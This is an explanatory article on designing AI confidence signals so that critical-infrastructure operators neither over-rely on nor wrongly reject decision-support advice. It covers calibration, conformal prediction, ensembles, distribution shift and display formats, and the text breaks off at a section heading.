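# Designing AI confidence signals to prevent over-reliance in critical infrastructure

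## Control rooms, decision support and over-reliance

Control room operators manage power grids, railways, airspace and process plants. Many now use decision support tools, which provide forecasts, warnings or recommended actions but leave the decision to the operator. Some of these tools use artificial intelligence (AI), and some of their advice is wrong. A confidence signal is any indication from an AI system of how likely its output is to be right, such as a percentage beside a recommendation, a coloured band, the word "probably" or an alarm with several levels. Designers add these signals to help operators act on good advice and catch bad advice.

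The main error to prevent is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice when the person could have caught the error. Researchers also call it automation bias or misuse. Few studies have tested confidence signals on working infrastructure operators, and much of the evidence comes from students, drivers and people solving puzzles. How well those results apply to operators depends on what their work involves.

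### What operators decide, and how fast

A transmission grid operator keeps the flow on every high-voltage line within its thermal limit. Too much current heats and stretches the conductor until protection equipment disconnects the line, which shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. Grid companies therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires that losing any single line or transformer must not overload the remaining equipment.

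Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), writing from inside the French grid company RTE, describe grid operators' work in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. Operators can reroute power by changing how lines connect, alter the output of some power stations, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. They look for a remedy for an overload mostly by hand and from experience, then test it in a simulator. Each remedy has its own deadline, because switching a line is quick but starting a power station can take hours. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call this deadline the Last Time To Decide, which is the moment when the overload becomes critical minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. Operators deal with most congestion in advance, but when flows shift unexpectedly, they have anything from several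 hours to a few minutes, according to *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022).

One day on part of the Dutch grid shows how large the search can be. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses a heavily congested day from the records of the grid company TenneT. In the grid's standard configuration, the worst-case N-1 loading was at least 100% in all 24 hours and peaked at 144%. Each hour had roughly 19,600 to 39,200 permitted configurations, which differ in how the switches inside substations group the incoming lines. An exact algorithm found a plan for the whole day, with five configuration changes, that kept the worst loading to about 80%. It took less than three minutes, not counting the time needed to calculate the power flows for every configuration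 beforehand.

The same test included an evolutionary search, a faster-growing family of methods that improves a population of candidate plans by trial and selection. It also returned plans, but none of them brought the loading below 100%. An operator who saw only those plans could have checked each one in a simulator, found the figures correct, and still not known that a far better plan existed. (The test treated the forecasts as exact, used a simplified model of power flow and involved no operators, so it says nothing about what people would have accepted.)

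Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely apart within a block of airspace called a sector. Their supervisors decide when to split a busy sector or merge quiet ones. Mussi and colleagues report that supervisors decide how to handle foreseeable changes, such as a military closure, up to an hour or two ahead. If a controller falls ill or a neighbouring sector overloads, supervisors and controllers have minutes to redraw boundaries or reroute flights. The information they need is spread across several platforms, and no integrated tool helps them decide how to divide the airspace.

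After a delay or a signal failure, a rail dispatcher repairs the timetable by changing the speed, route or platform of particular trains. The dispatcher does this within minutes in an emergency and over a few hours for a temporary obstruction. On a dense network, a local change can delay distant trains, so its full effect is hard to foresee.

A decision support tool shortens the search and predicts further ahead than a person can by hand. In the AlphaZero demonstration, the operator receives a set of switching actions with their predicted results and confirms one before anything happens on the grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Swiss dispatchers already have software that follows trains in real time and offers alternative routes. It also describes GridOptions, a TenneT control-room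 tool that sets out evidence for and against several options.

### Why the work invites over-reliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who relied too heavily on older, non-AI automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks acted on incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the systems had failed to flag. Both errors matter in a control room, where the absence of an alert implies that nothing is wrong.

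Accurate tools make over-reliance worse. Suppose a tool is right 98 times in 100 and a proper check takes five minutes. An operator who checks everything then spends, on average, more than four hours for each error found. Few people keep that up, especially when a deadline is approaching. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also links over-trust to systems that perform reliably most of the time, though it deals with language-model agents rather than control rooms.

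Operators also lose skill when they rely on automation. In 1983 Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared that operator is to step in when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates this for AI agents in general. Marot and colleagues point out that Bainbridge used power grids as an opening example. They count over-reliance and deskilling among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms, and they fear that persuasive recommendations would gradually erode staff's knowledge of their own part of the grid. They argue by analogy with earlier automation, and they recommend regular training and continued practice in solving problems by hand. An operator who has lost that knowledge is less able to take over when the system fails and can no longer tell when a recommendation looks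 odd.

### What 15 Nordic grid operators reported

For *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) sent a questionnaire to Nordic grid operators and received 15 replies. The respondents regarded automation as essential on a grid that wind and other variable sources have made harder to balance, but they raised concerns about reliability, stress and skills. Svensson's (2025) thesis on control-room work, *Being in Control*, gives fuller results from what appears to be the same questionnaire.

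Twelve of the 15 respondents expected more highly automated tools to make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about introducing them. Nine were also dissatisfied with their current tools. One complained of systems that "spit out the wrong answers or stop working when we rely on them". Another asked, about manual procedures, "will we forget how to do it without automation?" A third respondent said that staff double-check everything and would rather "calculate and model once and trust the processes". That wish is understandable, because the Nordic market is moving from hourly to quarter-hourly trading and another respondent thought it impossible to repeat the present manual work every 15 minutes. But dropping the double-checks would remove the step at which someone would notice an error.

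The sample of fifteen people is very small, so a single answer shifts a percentage by almost seven points, and the respondents held several different jobs. Svensson could not establish how many operators had received the questionnaire, so the response rate is unknown. The questions were about what operators think and expect of automation and support tools in general, and the answers do not measure how often operators accept wrong advice.

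### Four outcomes and two measures

To find out how often people over-rely on advice, a researcher needs to know whether each piece of advice was right and whether the person accepted it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The problem gets a good remedy | The operator loses a good remedy (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | A bad action goes ahead (over-reliance, if the operator could have caught the error) | The operator catches the error |

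Under-reliance, also called disuse, means rejecting correct AI advice. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance only if something on the screen or in the operator's knowledge could have revealed the mistake. Otherwise, the outcome is just as bad, but the fault lies with the tool, and a more careful operator would not have helped.

The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that a person accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. If F stands for the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, the correct rejection rate is 1 − F. Neither rate means much alone, since someone who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and someone who rejects everything never follows a bad recommendation. Psychologists therefore combine H and F into two measures:

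d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas come from signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out a signal from noise. The operator forms an impression of how sound each piece of advice is and accepts any that seems sounder than some cut-off. Right advice seems sounder on average, but the impressions vary, and the model assumes that they form two bell curves of equal width, one for right advice and one for wrong. If the curves are centred at +d′/2 and −d′/2 and the cut-off is at c, the accepted share of right advice, H, satisfies z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the accepted share of wrong advice, F, satisfies z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives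 the formula for d′, and adding them gives the formula for c.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the curves. It measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, regardless of how readily they agree in general. Response bias (c) measures that general readiness, and negative values mean the person is more inclined to agree.

An operator who accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has d′ = 1.28 and c = −0.64, because z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.50) is 0. A colleague who accepts 80% of right advice and 33% of wrong advice also has d′ = 1.28, but c is about −0.20, because z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.33) is −0.44. The equal d′ values mean that both tell right advice from wrong equally well. The colleague catches more errors (67% against 50%) only because the colleague is less inclined to accept advice of either kind.

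The colleague's extra caution also means rejecting more good recommendations. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right and 10 are wrong. The first operator accepts 81 right ones and 5 wrong ones, while the colleague accepts 72 right ones and, on average, 3.3 wrong ones. The colleague avoids 1.7 bad actions but gives up nine good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about five times as much harm as losing a good one. That may well be true on a grid, but it depends on the decision.

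A negative c is not in itself a failing either. If 90% of advice is right and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the model's best cut-off for a d′ of 1.28 is about −1.71, where an operator accepts roughly 86% of the wrong advice. The best cut-off rises to zero only when a wrong acceptance does nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection. So an operator who agrees with nearly everything a reliable tool recommends may be behaving sensibly on ordinary days, but keeping that habit becomes a problem when accepting wrong advice would do much more harm.

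### Why the aim is appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a tool will serve the operator well, whereas reliance is what the operator does with its advice. The two often go together, but an operator may distrust a forecast and use it anyway because the next trading period starts in four minutes, or trust a tool completely and still run every recommendation through the simulator because company rules require it. Mussi and colleagues blur the distinction when they define overtrust as human reliance that exceeds the AI's reliability. The distinction matters when testing a confidence signal, because a questionnaire can show that the signal changed how people feel about a tool even though H and F did not change.

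Simply making operators more suspicious would not help either. In the example, it would make the first operator behave like the colleague and reject nine good recommendations in every 100. A grid operator who rejects a sound switching plan may leave a line above its limit, or pay power stations to change their output when spare capacity was available. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

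That calls for higher sensitivity (d′) and a cut-off that suits the stakes. Suppose a confidence signal leads the first operator to look harder at doubtful recommendations, so that F falls from 0.50 to 0.33 while H stays at 0.90. Sensitivity rises from 1.28 to 1.72, and the operator catches the same additional errors as the cautious colleague without rejecting any more good advice. This requires a signal that is usually lower for wrong advice than for right advice. An operator can take the figure at face value only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of all advice marked 90% proves right.

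## How a confidence figure is produced and when it can be believed

A figure of 90% beside a switching plan might refer to confidence in the wind forecast behind the plan, the chance that a line's loading will fall within a predicted range, or the chance that the plan will work. Only the last is about the advice itself, and it is the hardest to calculate. Nobody can check whether a figure is calibrated without knowing what it refers to.

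### Inputs, predictions and actions

Grid plans start from uncertain inputs. Leyli-abadi and colleagues give weather-dependent generation and measurement errors as examples. Suppose a forecast puts a wind farm's output at 400 MW, and such forecasts are usually right to within 60 MW. An operator can use that range only after someone has worked out how it affects the load on the power lines. If a quarter of any extra output flows over a line with a 500 MW limit, another 60 MW of wind adds 15 MW to the line, or 3 percentage points of loading.

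The predicted loading also depends on demand, other power stations and simplifications in the power-flow model, so its range is usually wider than it would be if only the wind were uncertain. A grid company can compare the prediction with the meter reading an hour later. After a few hundred forecasts it knows how large the errors tend to be, and most methods for calculating confidence rely on that record of errors.

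Recommended actions rarely leave such a record, because the company carries out one plan and never sees what the others would have done. The meaning of a "right" recommendation also has to be defined. If it means that every line stays within its limit for the next two hours, the figure is a prediction about loading that can be checked against what happens. If it means that no clearly better plan existed, checking it takes another search through thousands of configurations, as in the Dutch example.

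### Why reinforcement learning makes this harder

Many experimental grid tools use reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for results such as low cost and lines within their limits, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. For a given action, a trained agent typically produces the probability that it will choose that action, an estimate of the total future reward, or both. Neither number is the chance that the action will succeed. If two switching actions are equally good, each may get a probability of 50%, although both would work. The reward estimate is in units that mean little to an operator.

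Uncertainty about outcomes also compounds over a sequence of decisions, as *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) points out. If five successive actions each have a 95% chance of going well and failures are independent, the chance that all five go well is about 77%.

Searching for the best action also biases the forecast shown to the operator, because the winner is often an action whose forecast happens to err on the favourable side. If 100 plans would all really leave the worst line at 95% loading, and their forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best-looking plan would have a forecast loading of about 87 or 88%. Each forecast is unbiased on its own, but the selected one is about 7 or 8 points too low. An engineer who wants a believable range for recommended plans therefore has to base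 it on the errors of recommended plans rather than those of forecasts in general.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that asked for agents that could rate their confidence in their own actions. The agents chose from more than 70,000 discrete actions. They could simulate an action on the current state of the grid, but they did not know future demand, generation or line failures. The organisers had no list of correct actions, so they scored low-confidence warnings by whether a blackout followed. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) also uses a measurable outcome, ranking candidate actions by the predicted risk of overload after each one.

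This problem is also unsolved in control-room tools. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GridOptions, the TenneT tool that presents several plans, still needed a way to quantify its uncertainty and reliability.

### Model probabilities and recalibration

The cheapest confidence figure comes straight from the model. Take a neural network that classifies switching plans as safe or unsafe. Its last step produces a raw score, z, and the function 1/(1 + e^−z) turns that score into a number between 0 and 1. The result looks like a probability, but the network learned to fit its training cases, and its figures for new cases are often too high. (A language model can also write a percentage as part of its answer, which is a different kind of figure.)

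In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) check calibration by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 70–80% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on 38 of them (76%), the forecasts are about right. If it rains on only 20, they were much too high.

Engineers can correct figures that are too high by recalibrating them on cases held out of training. In one common method, temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number, T, chosen to best fit the outcomes of those cases. With T = 2, a stated 99% becomes 91% and a stated 95% becomes 81%. In another method, they replace each figure with the actual success rate of cases with similar figures.

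The usual summary of what miscalibration remains is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share that proved right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, acc(b) is the share of right answers in the bin and conf(b) is the average stated confidence. An invented record of 1,000 recommendations gives an ECE of 3.9 percentage points:

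| Average stated confidence | Recommendations | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 300 | 78% | 2 points | 0.6 |
| 60% | 200 | 64% | 4 points | 0.8 |

A system can have a small ECE and still be badly overconfident in rare conditions. Suppose that 10 of the 500 recommendations in the top row came during storms and only 4 of those were right. Removing the storm cases would raise the row's accuracy only from 90% to 91%, so the table barely shows that the 95% figure was badly wrong during storms. ECE also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins, and a bin with only 20 cases can show a large gap by chance.

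### Calibration does not find errors

A tool that is right 75% of the time and always displays 75% is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But the figure is useless for finding errors, because it is the same for right and wrong advice. The tool lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right advice from wrong.

A second tool is also right in 75 of 100 cases, but it marks 60 recommendations at 95%, of which 57 are right, and the other 40 at 45%, of which 18 are right. It is as well calibrated as the first. An operator who checks the 40 doubtful recommendations will examine 22 of the 25 wrong ones, compared with an average of 10 when checking 40 of the first tool's recommendations at random.

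Analysts often measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right piece of advice has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This measure, called the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for the tool that always displays 75%, 0.82 for the tool with two levels, and 1 for a tool that perfectly separates right advice from wrong.

A tool can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. For example, a tool that marks all its right advice 60% and all its wrong advice 55% separates the two perfectly, but its percentages do not match how often the advice is right. Recalibration can correct the percentages, but it cannot add discrimination that the tool lacks. Temperature scaling does not change the order of yes-or-no predictions, such as safe or unsafe, so a wrong plan that ranked above a right one stays above it.

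### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. The average of their outputs serves as the forecast, and the spread among them is a measure of doubt. Suppose five networks forecast a power line's loading at 90, 91, 91, 91 and 92%. Their average is 91% and their standard deviation is 0.6 points. On another day they forecast 78, 85, 91, 97 and 104%. The average is again 91%, but the standard deviation is 9.1 points.

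Each network can also estimate how much the loading will vary for reasons that no model could foresee, such as gusts. The total variance then has two parts:

total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' forecasts

If every network estimates that random variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance from randomness is 9. On the first day the total variance is 9.4, a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, and nearly all of it comes from randomness. On the second day the total variance is 91, a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and most of it comes from disagreement between the networks. Researchers call the uncertainty from randomness aleatoric and the uncertainty from what the models haven't learned epistemic. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

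*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies this split to a simulated reinforcement-learning agent for local distribution grids. The agent estimates a distribution of future reward for each action, and the method produces several versions of that distribution, using either an ensemble or dropout, which switches off random parts of one network on each run. The spread within each version represents randomness on the grid, such as fluctuating solar output, while the distance between versions represents what the agent has not learned. This grades an action more directly than a loading forecast does, but in units of reward rather than as a chance of success.

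The spread of an ensemble's forecasts is not a calibrated probability, and it can be misleadingly small because the members usually share the same design and training data. If those data contain no case of a sensor stuck at one value, every member may produce the same wrong forecast from the false reading.

### Conformal prediction, worked through

Conformal prediction sets the width of a forecast range from the size of past errors. Gammerman, Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s (Bellotti and Zhao), and it works with almost any forecasting model. The simplest version for forecasting a number, such as line loading, works as follows.

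An engineer takes 99 past forecasts that were not used to train the model, calculates the absolute difference between each forecast and the measured loading, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the engineer adds one to the number of errors, multiplies the result by 0.90, and rounds up to a whole number. Here 100 × 0.90 is 90, so the engineer uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6 points, a new forecast of 91% loading becomes a range of 85–97%, which is below the line's limit of 100%.

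For 95% coverage, the engineer takes the 95th smallest error. If that error is 10 points, the range becomes 81–101% and crosses the limit. With the same forecast and evidence, the line looks safe at 90% coverage but looks as though it may overload at 95%. Choosing between the two is therefore a decision about risk, and the control room should make it before the display goes into use.

The rule assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. If the 99 old errors and the new one are ranked by size, the new error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 90th smallest old error only if it ranks in the top 10, which happens at most 10% of the time. For 99.5% coverage, the rule requires the 100th smallest old error, which does not exist when there are only 99, so the range becomes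 infinite.

Operators usually care more about the chance of an overload than about a two-sided range. The engineer can roughly estimate that chance from the same record by keeping the sign of each error. If 3 of the 99 measured loadings were more than 9 points above their forecasts, a forecast of 91% has about a 3% chance of ending above the 100% limit, provided that errors are similar at high and low loadings.

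When the answer is a category instead of a number, the method returns a set of possibilities. In a medical example from Bellotti and Zhao, the method replaces "disease B, 75%" with "B or D" at 95% confidence, and the doctor can order a test to tell them apart. Higher confidence requires larger sets, and at 100% the set contains every disease.

*Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar, 2026) uses the same rank rule to set how much spare capacity to leave on transmission lines. It also avoids the problem of selecting options that only look favourable. If power stations share any imbalance in fixed proportions and none reaches its limit, the errors in line loading do not depend on which generation schedule the optimiser picks, so margins based on past errors remain valid for the chosen schedule. The proof does not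 extend to switching plans, because switching changes how power spreads over the lines.

### Where the guarantee stops

The 90% describes how often the procedure's ranges contain the actual value across many forecasts, and it may not hold for the forecast on the screen. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) notes that an interval can meet its target on average and still miss systematically in particular market conditions. For example, if storms account for 5% of hours, a range that covers 93% of calm hours and only 33% of stormy ones still covers 90% overall. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes more generally that ranges of fixed size often understate uncertainty in hard cases and overstate it in easy ones. This is a problem for operators because advice matters most in the hard cases.

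Coverage of single lines is also a poor guide to coverage of the whole grid. Balaraman and colleagues tested their margins on a model network with 120 lines and transformers. Margins set for 90% coverage of each line held about 86% of the time per line, but they held for all lines at once in only 7 of 132 test cases (5.30%). Margins designed for the whole network held in 87% of cases, but they were sometimes wide enough to use up most of a line's capacity. Exceeding a margin does not overload a line that has spare capacity. When the researchers adjusted generation using the per-line margins, every line stayed within its limit in 131 of the 132 cases, at an average extra cost of 1.46%. This is encouraging, but all the cases came from sunny hours in a single July, and the researchers excluded changing conditions.

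The guarantee fails altogether under distribution shift, when new cases no longer resemble the data used to build or calibrate the model. A storm brings larger errors than the calm weeks in the record. A new grid layout changes how power flows, a faulty sensor supplies a wrong starting point, and an attacker can choose false data that the model handles badly. Zhang adds slower changes, such as ageing cables and transformers, whose effects may look like random noise. *EnergyMamba* (2026), on forecasting energy use, points out that even ordinary seasonal changes can violate exchangeability.

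Australia's electricity market, for example, moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) reports that a 90% interval based on errors from before the change, and then held fixed, covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Prices differ from line loadings, but the interval is calculated the same way, and nothing in the interval itself would have shown that it had stopped working.

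### Partial replies

Mondrian conformal prediction sorts past cases into groups and calibrates each group separately. Suppose 79 of the 99 errors in the worked example came from calm hours and 20 from storms. For 90% coverage, the rule takes the 72nd smallest calm error and the 19th smallest storm error. If these are 4 and 14 points, a forecast of 91% becomes 87–95% in calm weather and 77–105% in a storm. The operator can see from the wider range that the forecast is less reliable in a storm, and gets a tighter range in calm weather.

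Calibrating each group separately requires enough past errors in every group. Twenty storm errors, for example, are too few to produce a finite range at 99% coverage. Someone must also define the groups in advance and know which one applies when the forecast appears. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average within each group, so it may be lower for an exceptional storm than for a typical one. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the boundaries between groups less strict by giving more weight to past errors from similar operating conditions, which helps only if similar conditions are on record.

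Other methods adjust the range as results come in. Adaptive conformal inference, which Li tests and *EnergyMamba* builds on, widens the range after each miss and narrows it after each success. For a 10% miss rate, a miss might add 0.9 points to the range on each side and a success remove 0.1, so that nine successes cancel one miss. Over time this brings the miss rate close to 10%, even when conditions change. A miss rate on target may satisfy an auditor, but Li shows that it guarantees nothing about the next interval, which is the one a dispatcher has to act on. A range that is too wide for half of a month and too narrow for the other half can produce the right monthly miss rate without being right on any day.

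When the date of a change is known, as with a new grid layout, engineers can discard the old errors and start again. Li proves that if the errors are independent, the expected gap between actual and stated coverage then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of new cases, so halving the gap takes four times as many cases. After a large simulated change, coverage at the 50th forecast differed from the stated 90% by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the best method that did not use the date. In real data, however, even the best method's interval fifty days after the Australian change would have covered fewer than half of the remaining 351 days, which suggests that the errors kept growing. Storms come with less warning than market reforms, and a storm may end before fifty forecasts have been made.

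Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and withhold or qualify the confidence figure. Zhang compares the agent's epistemic uncertainty with a threshold and, when it is too high, hands control to a slower, conservative optimiser. Simple checks can catch missing values or a sensor stuck at one reading, but subtler cases are harder to detect. On a large grid, each input has so many dimensions that most cases lie about equally far from one another, so distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Attackers can also make changes so small that the false data look normal. The absence of a warning therefore does not show that conditions are familiar, and someone must keep comparing stated confidence with results after the tool enters service.

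### A hydrogen-leak forecaster

Ships that run on compressed hydrogen refuel through a connection that can leak into a confined space. Hydrogen can burn once it reaches a concentration of 4% in air, and existing sensors show only the current concentration. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system that forecasts how a leak will spread and gives the operator a confidence map. The system combines several of the methods above and has measured results, though no operators took part in the tests.

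The system first uses seven neural networks to estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. The average of their outputs is the estimate, and the standard deviation is the measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process then predicts the concentration at chosen points and times. This kind of model describes a family of curves that fit the data, and the range of those curves widens where data are scarce. The researchers used 10 computer simulations and 22 experiments in a channel 5.8 metres long, and held back four experiments for the final test of the concentration forecasts.

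The leak-rate estimates were off by an average of 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. The concentration forecasts were off by an average of 1.76 percentage points of hydrogen when given the true leak rate, and by 2.49 points when given the estimated rate, as in real use. The sensors are accurate to about 1 point. An error of 2.49 points is large compared with the danger threshold of 4%.

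The forecasting model's ranges were too wide. Its 50% range contained 88.3% of the readings, and its 95% range contained 99.0%. Flehmig and colleagues call the estimates well calibrated and their excess caution acceptable for safety, but by the strict definition of calibration, a 50% range that contains 88% of readings is badly calibrated. The 95% range was on average 12.8 percentage points wide, more than three times the concentration at which hydrogen starts to burn, so an operator may often be unable to tell from it whether hydrogen will reach that concentration. The 14,694 readings also came from only four experiments, so they are weak evidence of how the ranges would perform in another leak.

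An alternative version of the model was overconfident instead. Its 95% ranges often missed the true value in large leaks, although its average error during development was smaller (1.16 points against 1.79). Choosing a model by accuracy alone would have favoured this version, and the researchers expected operators to trust its narrow ranges when they should not.

Large leaks are also where the two-stage design is weakest. The networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had few examples, and a low leak estimate leads to a low concentration forecast. The Gaussian process receives the estimated rate as a single number, so its range does not include the uncertainty in that estimate. To judge that uncertainty, an operator would also have to check how much the seven networks disagree. The design includes monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and faulty sensor data,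 but the researchers have not yet built that monitoring, and they present the system as a proof of concept.

They advise operators to act conservatively when a forecast is uncertain, triggering a preventive measure such as ventilation or slower fuelling rather than waiting. An emergency shutdown that does not depend on the AI still operates when sensor readings reach the flammability limit. The advice makes sense where an unnecessary precaution does far less harm than a missed leak. But with ranges as wide as these, an operator who acted whenever the 95% range reached 4% would interrupt many fuelling operations for leaks that were never going to become dangerous. On a power grid, the cautious choice may not be obvious, because rejecting a doubtful switching plan can leave a line overloaded.

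## Formats for showing confidence and what people understand from them

Suppose a tool recommends a switching plan and gives it a 90% chance of keeping every line within its limit until 16:00. A designer can show that message in many ways. In the invented examples below, only one line is at risk, its loading peaks at 16:00 with a forecast of 91%, and the forecast errors follow a bell curve.

| Format | What the operator sees |
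|---|---|
| Percentage | "90% likely to keep all lines within limits until 16:00" |
| Frequency | "9 of 10 such plans kept all lines within limits" |
| Words | "Very likely to work" |
| Category | "Confidence: high" |
| Interval | "Peak loading 82–100% (80% range)" |
| Fan chart | A forecast line inside nested bands that widen towards 16:00, when the 50% band covers 86–96% and the 95% band covers 77–105% |
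| Shaded area on a map | The part of the grid where an overload could occur, shaded by its probability |
| Colour or icon | A green tick beside the plan |
| Trend line | A line showing that confidence in the plan has fallen from 97% to 90% in the past hour |

The 80% interval and the 90% probability express the same risk of overload. The interval leaves a 10% chance of a higher value and a 10% chance of a lower one, and only a higher value overloads the line. An operator comparing two plans, one shown in each format, could easily think the 90% plan is safer.

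### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage takes up little space and makes plans easy to compare, but people can read it without knowing what it is a percentage of.

Operators at a Swedish paper mill must decide when to start bleaching pulp for a brighter grade of paper. They have to decide well ahead because the bleached pulp takes between 3 and 14 hours to replace the old pulp in the storage towers. Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026), in *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, built an interactive mock-up of a tool that forecasts brightness. It showed confidence as a percentage with a gauge, and drew a blurred band around the forecast line. In a trial at the mill, four operators worked through an imagined shift with it, thinking aloud, and then answered questions.

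Most of the operators took the mock-up's confidence of 42% as the chance that the forecast would match the outcome. This is a sensible reading, but brightness varies continuously, so "match" means little without a tolerance. The same forecast could have a 42% chance of being within half a unit of the actual brightness and a 90% chance of being within one and a half units. One operator remarked that the number meant little without context, and operators wanted to know whether the forecast was acceptably close to the target. The researchers later added the target and a fuller explanation of the score.

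An operator choosing a start time needs to know the chance that the pulp will be bright enough in time for the paper machine. The chance of a match, even with a tolerance, may be the wrong figure for this decision. The mill can use a little dye to correct pulp that is too bright, but it cannot sell paper that is too dark as the grade the customer ordered.

People tend to respond more favourably to "90% likely to stay within limits" than to the equivalent "10% likely to overload a line", a bias known as the framing effect. Ljungberg and Kjellberg first planned to require both versions on the screen. They dropped the idea because designers and engineers struggled to sketch it in a workshop and no operator had asked for it. Neither reason shows that operators are immune to framing, and displaying both versions takes one extra line of text.

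An operator who sees a frequency, such as "9 of 10 such plans worked", can tell that it comes from a record of similar cases, but not what counts as similar or, often, how many cases the record includes. If it includes only ten plans and nine worked, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 55% to almost 100%. If 900 of 1,000 worked, the plausible range is about 88–92%. Showing both records as "9 of 10" hides this difference, so the display should give the actual count.

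The best evidence for frequencies comes from medicine. Ljungberg and Kjellberg cite a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues, in which showing how often the AI had been right helped people adjust their reliance, while calibrated probabilities alone were not enough. All four mill operators also valued a screen that compared past forecasts with what had happened, and one called it the most helpful feature. In earlier interviews, however, another operator raised the problem of distribution shift, objecting that conditions keep changing, so a good record would create "a false sense of security".

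### Ranges, fan charts and blurred bands

A forecast without a range looks more exact than it is. Ljungberg and Kjellberg cite a study by Kay and colleagues in which users of a public transport app often read too much precision into a single predicted time. An interval corrects that impression by showing how far off the forecast might be, in the operator's units.

People can misread intervals in other ways. An operator may take the ends of the range as the lowest and highest possible values, although the actual value should fall outside an 80% range one time in five. They may also assume that all values in the range are equally likely, when those near the middle are usually more likely. A fan chart counters both errors by nesting several ranges, and it shows how uncertainty grows with time. But it takes up more of the screen, and someone who has not learned to read it may think the widening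 bands mean the load is growing.

The mill mock-up used a blurred band, which fades out instead of ending at a line. One operator correctly described the blur as the margin within which the outcome might fall. Another said he did not understand the colours around the curve. One preferred both the graph and the percentage.

Blur avoids suggesting that the range has a hard edge, but it hides where the range ends, which is a serious problem when the operator needs to know whether the range crosses a limit. In the switching example, a blurred band around 91% would not show whether the chance of exceeding 100% was 2% or 10%. A thin line at the limit, with the chance of crossing it printed alongside, would give the operator that information.

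The case for blur over other formats is also weak. Ljungberg and Kjellberg summarise experiments by Karagappa and colleagues on public dashboards for epidemics. Coloured markers performed worst, and ordinary confidence bands had no significant advantage. In a follow-up, participants performed better with small circular symbols than with blur or overlapping bands. In about a third of the estimation tasks, participants lacked the information they needed to answer accurately. Ljungberg and Kjellberg nevertheless chose blur for the mill, partly because they judged it more intuitive.

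The trial measured how operators interpreted the display and how well they accepted it. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average ratings were 0.9 for usefulness, 1.0 for satisfaction and 0.67 for comprehensibility and trustworthiness. These averages are only a rough indication, because four people took part and one of them gave consistently negative ratings. The trial did not test whether the display would lead anyone to start bleaching at a better time.

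### Shaded areas on a map

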